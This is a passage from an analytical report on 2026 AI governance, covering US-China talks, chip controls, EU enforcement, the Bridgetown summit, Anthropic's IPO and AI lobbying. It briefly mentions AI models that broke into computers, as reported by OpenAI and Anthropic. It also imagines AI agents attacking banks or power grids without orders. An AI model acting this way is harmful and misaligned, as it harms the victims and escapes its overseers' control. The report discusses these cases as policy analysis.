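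The US administration fears losing its lead over China. It accepts direct talks with Beijing and voluntary promises from companies, such as the White House Accord, but it opposes new international bodies. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official announced in September that the United States would ask the G20, a group of large economies, not to create any institution for governing AI. This goes further than rejecting a particular rule, because it would leave no international body responsible for proposing one.

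The Chinese government says more about loss of control. A Chinese standards committee included it in the AI Safety Governance Framework it revised in September 2025, and Xi said in Washington and Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. But China also wants the growth AI could bring, and it fears losing access to foreign chips. When a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in May that China and the US would hold talks, he put promoting AI's development before improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China prefers the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

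The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", and its code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. The EU also fears losing ground to American and Chinese companies, which was the main theme of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission. The EU relies mainly on its own regulators but also supports wider efforts. The Commission and 32 countries have signed a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

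Britain has been more selective about which joint statements it signs. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, objecting that the text lacked practical clarity and didn't sufficiently address national security. In November 2026 it signed a more technical declaration in Paris, so it seems to have objected to vagueness more than to joint action. India has put growth first. Its November 2025 governance guidelines include "Innovation over Restraint" among seven principles and focus on harms such as deepfakes and bias. The summit India hosted in February 2026 was about AI's "impact", whereas Britain's 2023 summit was about its "safety".

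Developing countries have no single official document setting out their position, but their leaders speak most often about exclusion. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned in November that inequality will grow if a few wealthy regions keep the capacity to build and govern AI, TechCentral.ie reports. These countries fear that restraint would make the present gap permanent, and they want decisions made at the UN because they have a vote there.

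In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain, jointly warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. Each government therefore knew what the others had publicly accepted. But Trump took office fourteen months later, and US agreement under Biden is poor evidence of what Trump believes.

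The nearest equivalent in 2026 is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl. It names misuse in hacking and in weapons of mass destruction, and risks from growing autonomy, "including loss of control". Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies promised to publish test results in a common format and to share information about serious incidents. Nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 9 November. That day's list did not include the United States, China, India, Google, Meta or xAI. By 23 November, President Macron of France counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 company leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety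 Framework* (2026).

### Safety, human control and superintelligence

In Chinese a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. When Xi speaks of AI's "safety risks", he may therefore mean threats to the state as well as accidents, and Chinese rules for chatbots do require answers that reflect "core socialist values". The American and British governments have moved away from the word "safety". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For poorer countries, safety includes whether a model works in their languages. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel reported in a brief published on the eve of the Bridgetown summit that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

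The meaning of "human control" varies even more, because the phrase doesn't specify who should control what. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to supervise and stop certain AI systems. Developers who signed the Paris Declaration promised that they themselves would be able to shut down their models. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, used similar words about officers making military decisions. Mottley wants her government to be able to cut off a foreign company's model in an emergency. If an American developer's agents attacked a bank in Barbados, the developer's having a working off switch might not satisfy her, because she could not press it. The EU, the developers, Bessent and Mottley could all sign a statement that AI must remain under human control, but each would expect something different from it.

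The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence", abbreviated to "SI", for artificial intelligence in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. By that usage, the Statement on Superintelligence would call for prohibiting ordinary chatbots. An official who reads about a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China could think the two countries are discussing machines more capable than humanity, when they may be discussing software that already exists.

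Even people who use the word in its usual sense can draw opposite conclusions from it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to overpower everyone else. The second expects people to lose control of it, with extinction or permanent powerlessness as the likely result. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these views. Andrea Miotti, one of the four people who wrote the paper, leads a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

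They observe that the first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will be, and disagree mainly about whether its builders could control it. Two governments could therefore both believe that superintelligence is close and immensely powerful, yet one would conclude that it must hurry and the other that everyone must stop. Harris's global clarity requires agreement on whether AI can be controlled as well as on how powerful it will be.

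### What Washington and Beijing agreed, by their own accounts

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai trace contact between the US and Chinese governments on AI to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. A year later, the two leaders agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that the United States and China would hold their own talks on AI. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. At the end of Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments announced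 that they would hold another round by November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The table compares how the two governments described these agreements and the November meeting in Shenzhen, held during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
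| Its purpose | Discussing risks and benefits | Discussing risks and benefits |
| What each side added in September | Both leaders will use the term "super intelligence" | The two countries can jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI |
| What the leaders agreed or discussed in Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
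| Where the Shenzhen account appeared | A television interview with Bessent | An official summary of the meeting |

The September accounts largely match. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose, date and channel as the White House, but calls the subject AI. The Chinese foreign ministry published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Its statement was only a page long and gave few details, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*. Xi's remark about preventing misuse and abuse comes from China's summary of the talks, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

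The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Comparing test methods would be progress, since governments that test differently cannot easily agree on whether a model is dangerous. But these were only Bessent's expectations, and the Chinese accounts of September and November do not mention testing.

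The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions safety risks and human control but nothing military. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. The leaders had an opportunity to record it, because they signed a joint declaration on strategic stability and international security with Vladimir Putin the same day, according to the Romanian article *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

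Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. If a general approved an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first version of the agreement but satisfy the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

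### What the two governments now know together

The dialogue and the incident channel are common knowledge because both governments announced them within a day of each other. Each can also be sure that the other is willing to publicly admit that AI carries risks. That admission is less than the two countries accepted at Bletchley in 2023, but it comes from the leaders who would have to act on it now.

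Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each government would give. If a Chinese company's agents broke into computers abroad and officials in Beijing decided the matter was too small to mention, Washington would hear nothing, just as it would if there had been no break-in. Until the two governments agree on a list of reportable incidents, neither can infer much from the other's silence.

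The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent attacked a power grid without orders from anyone, the government responsible for the company could say so before the victim retaliated. The victim would have reason to doubt the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. The message would be more credible if the government had already reported smaller accidents that the other side could check.

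The Shenzhen agreement is weaker as common knowledge than either of these. Trump and Xi may well share an understanding, since they know what they said to each other. But Chinese commanders have no Chinese document that records it, American allies have only Bessent's word for it, and a future president could deny that it existed. The two governments also have a record of agreeing on words without agreeing on their meaning. In May they both endorsed "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that they define it differently.

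### The chip rule of 16 November

In the months before Shenzhen, the United States relaxed some of its export controls. It allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading AI chip, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Then on 16 November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rent time on them in other countries.

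CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the new rule requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would retaliate if Washington pressed ahead. Neither the Chinese summary of the meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips.

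The American and Chinese governments can interpret the same rule in opposite ways. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he could see the rule as a safety measure. A Chinese official could just as easily conclude that American talk of risk is a way to hold China back. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, and blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China. She said that the scandal had exposed a fight within the American government, and that Chinese officials no longer knew whom they could talk to.

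Chip controls could also have mixed effects on the race. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, a country well ahead of its rival could safely pause, while the country behind had more reason to race. If export controls widen the American lead, they may make it safer for the United States to slow down but give China more reason to speed up. So far the administration has used the lead as a reason to keep going.

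### Whether each side uses the other as its reason to continue

People who see no hope of an agreement often say that each government uses the other's lack of restraint to justify carrying on. American statements partly support this. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also". Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models supports the claim more directly.

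But Trump more often talks about winning. Berkowitz reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. This different reason for racing matters for Harris's argument because a government that races to win would not stop merely because it trusted its rival to stop.

The Chinese foreign ministry's statements fit the claim less well. In May its spokesman called China and America the leading AI powers and said they needed to work together, and in November the ministry objected to the chip rule. It did not say in either case that China must keep building AI because America will not stop. China threatens to answer American trade controls with its own, but that threat is about trade, not the pace of AI. In September, *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan, a proposal for restraint that it saw as aimed at China.

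Chinese officials may have unstated motives, and a government can ask for cooperation even if it intends to race anyway. Still, because China has publicly asked for cooperation, the United States could test its sincerity by proposing a specific limit on both countries. Neither government reported such a proposal in its account of the September or November meetings.

Trump's statements make American intentions hard to read. CNA reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, he told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. A Chinese planner might expect some American restraint after the second remark, but would expect none if he took the first seriously. In the RAND model, a country that thinks its rival is unworried has little reason to hold back, however worried it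 is itself.

The two presidents may have another chance when the G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form. The summit's main subjects are deregulation, energy security and new technologies. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that Washington has narrowed the agenda and not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

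A G20 statement is not binding, but Stan notes that governments cite such language when they make their own rules. Canada has signalled that it will argue for a balance between innovation and safety. It can cite a warning from the chair of the G20-linked Financial Stability Board, who told the group's finance ministers that hacking with AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Washington does not want an international body of that kind for AI.

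### What Europe enforces and what it postponed

The European Union has stronger legal powers over frontier developers than any other Western government. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from them, test their models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual sales is about eleven days' revenue, and a developer in a close race might pay that for a lead of several months. Exclusion from a market of 450 million people is therefore the more serious threat.

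The Union was less firm about the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of these systems must check their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

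Nobody had shown that hiring software was safer than lawmakers thought in 2024. The Commission presented the delay as a way to simplify the rules and help European companies compete, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. Europe might have needed some delay even without foreign competition, so the postponement does not prove that competition overrode a shared view of risk. It does show that a government can give companies another sixteen months to deploy these systems without the safeguards, even when its description of the danger has not changed.

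The Union may have treated the two sets of rules differently because they apply to different companies. Duties on hiring and lending software fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the heaviest duties on frontier models fall mostly on American companies. Europe is unlikely to build the most capable AI first, so it gives up less by restraining those who might. If a European company took the lead, the Commission would be tempted, as Washington is, to avoid restraining it.

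### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown to open discussion of a framework that governments could use to manage AI risks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said beforehand that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something each country could use to build its own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated text and left out military AI. Gill expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts, Global Issues reports.

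According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Because they spoke in front of one another, each government now knows that most of the others have some concern about AI, though the speeches do not establish that they share the same one.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to develop the framework within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight. He wanted common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and reports of serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, adds that he asked for comparable assessments and common terminology but no single model for every country. Common terminology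 would address some of the confusion over words like "control". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for the framework. Mediafax reports that he will recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI.

Mottley's requests were more concrete. She told an interviewer that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" for the developer's models, as "a condition of the sale". A small country has little influence over how an American company trains a model, but it can set terms for buying access. Its market is too small to worry a developer, though, so the demand would be more effective if many countries made it together. Macron proposed something similar when he said that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris principles.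 His proposal resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties.

The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' ability to build and manage AI. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share pools of AI chips. Finland's transport ministry summed up the main message as human-centred development, good governance and a fairer distribution of benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the Call is a political appeal without firm funding and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

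Poorer countries have very little capacity to respond when something goes wrong. Citing the World Bank, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank counts roughly 25 low-income countries, so about three quarters of them must have no team. Many also lack the experts and computing power to test models built in other countries. Their governments would have to take a developer's word that a model is safe, or rely on tests that weren't done in their languages.

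### Why poorer countries may distrust a shared assessment

A developing country can distrust an international account of AI risk even if the account is accurate. Governments use such accounts to justify limits, and those limits most restrict countries that have not yet built the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and required the other members to do without. India considered this discriminatory and has never joined. Developing countries could fear a similar arrangement for AI, in which the first countries to build powerful systems decide these are too dangerous for anyone else to have.

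The cost of proving that a system is safe could have the same effect without any ban. If a rule required a $5 million evaluation of every new general-purpose model, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up in Nairobi might have to close. Many developers in poorer countries also build on models that anyone can download and modify, and rules against misuse could make such models scarce. The November chip rule gives this suspicion some support, because a Malaysian company now needs a licence to import chips that an American company can bring into Malaysia without one.

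The best reply is that a limit on the most capable models would restrict only a few very rich companies. Barbados does not plan to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so it would give up nothing by supporting such a limit. It would gain some protection, because an AI agent can attack computers anywhere and the countries with the fewest response teams would be among the slowest to recover. A small government could also learn from a shared assessment what it is buying, which it cannot find out by itself.

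This reply gets weaker over time if the limit never changes. If training costs fell as fast as computation does in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost a little over $1 million in four years. The limit would then apply to universities and small companies in countries that had agreed to it when it did not affect them. Those countries would have reason to ask, before agreeing, how the limit could change and to request a say in the decision.

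They could also ask for money, as developing countries did over ozone. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion. That is less than 3 per cent of a year's private investment in American AI, by Chatham House's figure. The Bridgetown declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

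## How commercial interests weaken or use a shared view of risk

Private investors supply most of the money behind AI and expect a return. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model. In its prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Despite this warning, the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

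### Who gains from speed, caution and openness

Businesses in the AI industry want different things. In the table, openness means publishing a model's weights, so anyone can run and change a copy.

| | Speed | Caution | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | New models bring in most of the revenue | Prevents accidents, and costs less if rivals are careful too | Gives customers a cheap substitute |
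| Chip makers | Sells more chips | Brings little, unless an accident would halt construction | Adds customers who run their own models |
| Cloud companies | Rents out more computing power | Brings little | Free models still need servers |
| Investors | Raises the value of their shares | Protects them from a ruinous accident | Depends on which companies they own |
| Firms that buy AI | Brings better tools sooner | Means fewer failures to answer for | Lowers prices and makes it easier to switch |

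Developers depend most on releasing new models quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Cloud companies have less to fear from a pause, because their customers sign long contracts. By the end of September, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Two of its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion. Google is also a rival, but by the logic of the RAND model, it has slightly less reason to race Anthropic because it would gain if Anthropic won.

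Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the rival AI developers, so it cares less about which one wins than about how much they all build. It joined AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft in buying another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. Some of that money will come back to them as orders.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little control over it. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so shareholders who want the company to move faster can sell their shares but cannot outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. This makes Anthropic a good test of whether leaders who fear AI can resist market pressure. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows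 not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

### What a month's delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If revenue stayed at that average, delaying a new model by a month would cost the company at most $5.65 billion in revenue during that month. The loss would be that large only if customers bought nothing while they waited and never made up for it later. In fact, they would keep paying for the existing models, so Anthropic would lose only the additional business that the new model would have brought in.

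Its recent growth gives a better idea of that loss. Average monthly revenue rose by $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $0.6 billion a month. A delay that stopped this growth for one month would cost the company about $0.6 billion in that month and in each later month until it caught up. After nine or ten months, the total would pass $5.65 billion, so the upper bound does not cover the lasting cost of falling behind.

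Anthropic could survive a few such months. Even before it sold its shares, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $69.8 billion in computing payments due over the next year. Its market position is less secure. Yeni Şafak reports that neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has led the market for long, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The revenue a developer earns from each new AI system is an interim return, and in the RAND model such returns can keep a race going no matter how dangerous everyone thinks it is.

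Mowshowitz finds the same pressure in the prospectus. He reads it as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, one of the two developments that led Amodei to call for a slower pace. He also concludes that the company will not slow down alone. But less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic announced a six-week delay that required nothing of its rivals. Six weeks' revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion, though again the real cost is probably much lower.

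### How companies shape what others know

A company can influence what the public believes about AI without lying, for example through its contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the demand after the news site Vox reported it. While such terms last, a worried researcher cannot tell whether former colleagues are silent because they are content or because they signed.

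Developers also decide who may study their models. In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter asking companies not to suspend or sue people who tested models in good faith. Even the investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack had to accept the scope OpenAI set.

Companies also pay for much of the research on AI's effects. Anthropic has promised $200 million for work with governments on economic change. The money may produce good research, but a company is unlikely to choose the questions whose answers would hurt it most.

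Omissions from companies' own reports are easier to measure. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the world's 100 most valuable listed companies as of December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI. People then checked every classification.

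Thirty-two per cent of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus eight points. The table gives the share of the largest 100 that acknowledged some of the risks.

| Risk | Companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
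| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 4% |
| AI acting against human goals | 2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The researchers compared these figures with the judgments of 272 experts and found no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies mentioned it. The experts rated racing and concentration of power among the most severe risks. A grocery chain has little reason to discuss either, but the 100 largest companies also include 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of these 13 acknowledged discrimination, two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals, and none acknowledged the race they are in. Investors who relied on these documents would not learn about that race, which is the problem Harris wants everyone to understand.

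A company that says nothing may still be managing a risk well. The documents date from early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The study leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not listed companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help fund the researchers' institute. Saeri and colleagues state that no funder influenced the results. The results are unflattering to the companies, which is some reason to trust the results.

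### Lobbying and the midterm elections

In 2025, 3,570 people lobbied the American government on AI at least once, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent three years earlier. Companies and their trade associations did 82 per cent of the hiring. Most of these lobbyists also worked on other subjects, so lobbying firms' income from AI work gives a better idea of the scale. That income was almost $130 million for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

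The largest spenders on lobbying are long-established technology companies with many interests. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet and $9.36 million for Microsoft. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Specialised AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* puts Anthropic's total for 2025 at $3.1 million and OpenAI's at nearly $3 million. Figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI in the first nine months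 of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimates that those two and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September. Their filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to different accounting methods.

These are small amounts for such companies. Anthropic earned its third-quarter lobbying budget of $2.11 million in about sixteen minutes.

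Some of this lobbying is for more coordination. OpenAI asked for protection from competition law when rivals share information, and any agreement to slow down would probably need such protection. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, by contrast, lobbied on changes to export controls. Groups that fear losing from AI also lobby. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

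Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections. Public First, a political group that favours stricter rules and counts Amodei among its donors, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that favours regulation, spent over $1 million, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but the midterm spending does not support his claim.

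Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison is misleading because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Leading the Future's most visible success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. The two groups spent more than $21 million on that race. Afterwards, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift. Frontier developers have reason to listen to their staff, since Anthropic's annual revenue is over $6.6 million per employee.

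The industry then became less visible. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. By attacking Bores so publicly, Leading the Future had shown candidates that its support could hurt them. It may still get what it wants, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which helps a group that wants to prevent a law. But its spending does not guarantee that candidates will take its side. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

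### Playing the danger down, or playing it up

Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI. Others compare them to tobacco and oil companies, which played down dangers they understood. In January 1954 American tobacco companies took out newspaper advertisements denying that anyone had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and for decades they paid for research that kept the question open. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company emphasised doubt in public.

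Frontier developers do not fit the pattern of tobacco companies, which hid their research on cancer, very well. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called AI an extinction risk in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of break-ins by their own models within weeks of finding them. The comparison works better for the large listed companies in Saeri and colleagues' sample, although they have mostly kept quiet about the risks and have not denied them. It also fits some of the lobbying. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' campaign was partly about deterring regulation, PYMNTS reports.

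Other critics think developers exaggerate the danger to attract investors, who may want to own part of a product powerful enough to end the world. If this were Anthropic's strategy, one would expect it to emphasise extinction most when asking investors for a record sum. Mowshowitz thinks it did the opposite in its prospectus, where he finds that it treats existential risk only briefly, presents most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones, and tries to sound like a normal company. This is one man's judgment, and the section on risks is about 94 pages long, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders cannot easily sue over a danger they were told about. The warnings in a prospectus are therefore weak evidence of what its writers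 believe.

Some people also suspect that developers want regulation to shut out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. A compulsory evaluation costing $5 million might close a start-up, but Anthropic earns that much in about forty minutes. However, DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows that a company can profit from a rule that also protects everyone.

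The evidence for regulatory capture in AI is mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on Anthropic but not on start-ups, because they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Support for licensing every powerful model would be more suspicious, since that would also burden start-ups. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive have also funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation, even though their companies sell similar products. That disagreement would be hard to explain if profit alone determined what developers said about risk.

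People may suspect AI developers of hiding their models' dangers, or of exaggerating them as advertising. Neither suspicion settles whether the danger is real, since a company may gain from a true warning and some warnings come from people with nothing to sell. But both make a shared understanding harder to reach, because they give people a reason to dismiss whatever a developer tells them about risk.

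### The argument over open-weight models

This distrust is strongest when developers of closed models warn about open-weight ones. The safety case against publishing weights is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Supporters of publishing weights reply that it lets researchers study AI without a company's permission and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. These are the fears of chaos and concentrated power that Harris described.

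Closed developers also have a lot to lose to open models. Yeni Şafak cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. By one measure, the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. A ban on powerful open models would ease this pressure on prices, so customers and chip makers have reason to oppose it whatever its effect on safety.

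The four-month gap also limits how much closed developers can achieve by being cautious. Since September 2026, OpenAI has reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for vetted users. If open models are equally close behind in hacking, anyone might be able to download a comparable model early in 2027. OpenAI's restrictions would then give software companies about four months to repair their products, but would not stop criminals from getting the same abilities after that. Stopping them would require the developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese, to hold back too.

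### Putting a price on the danger

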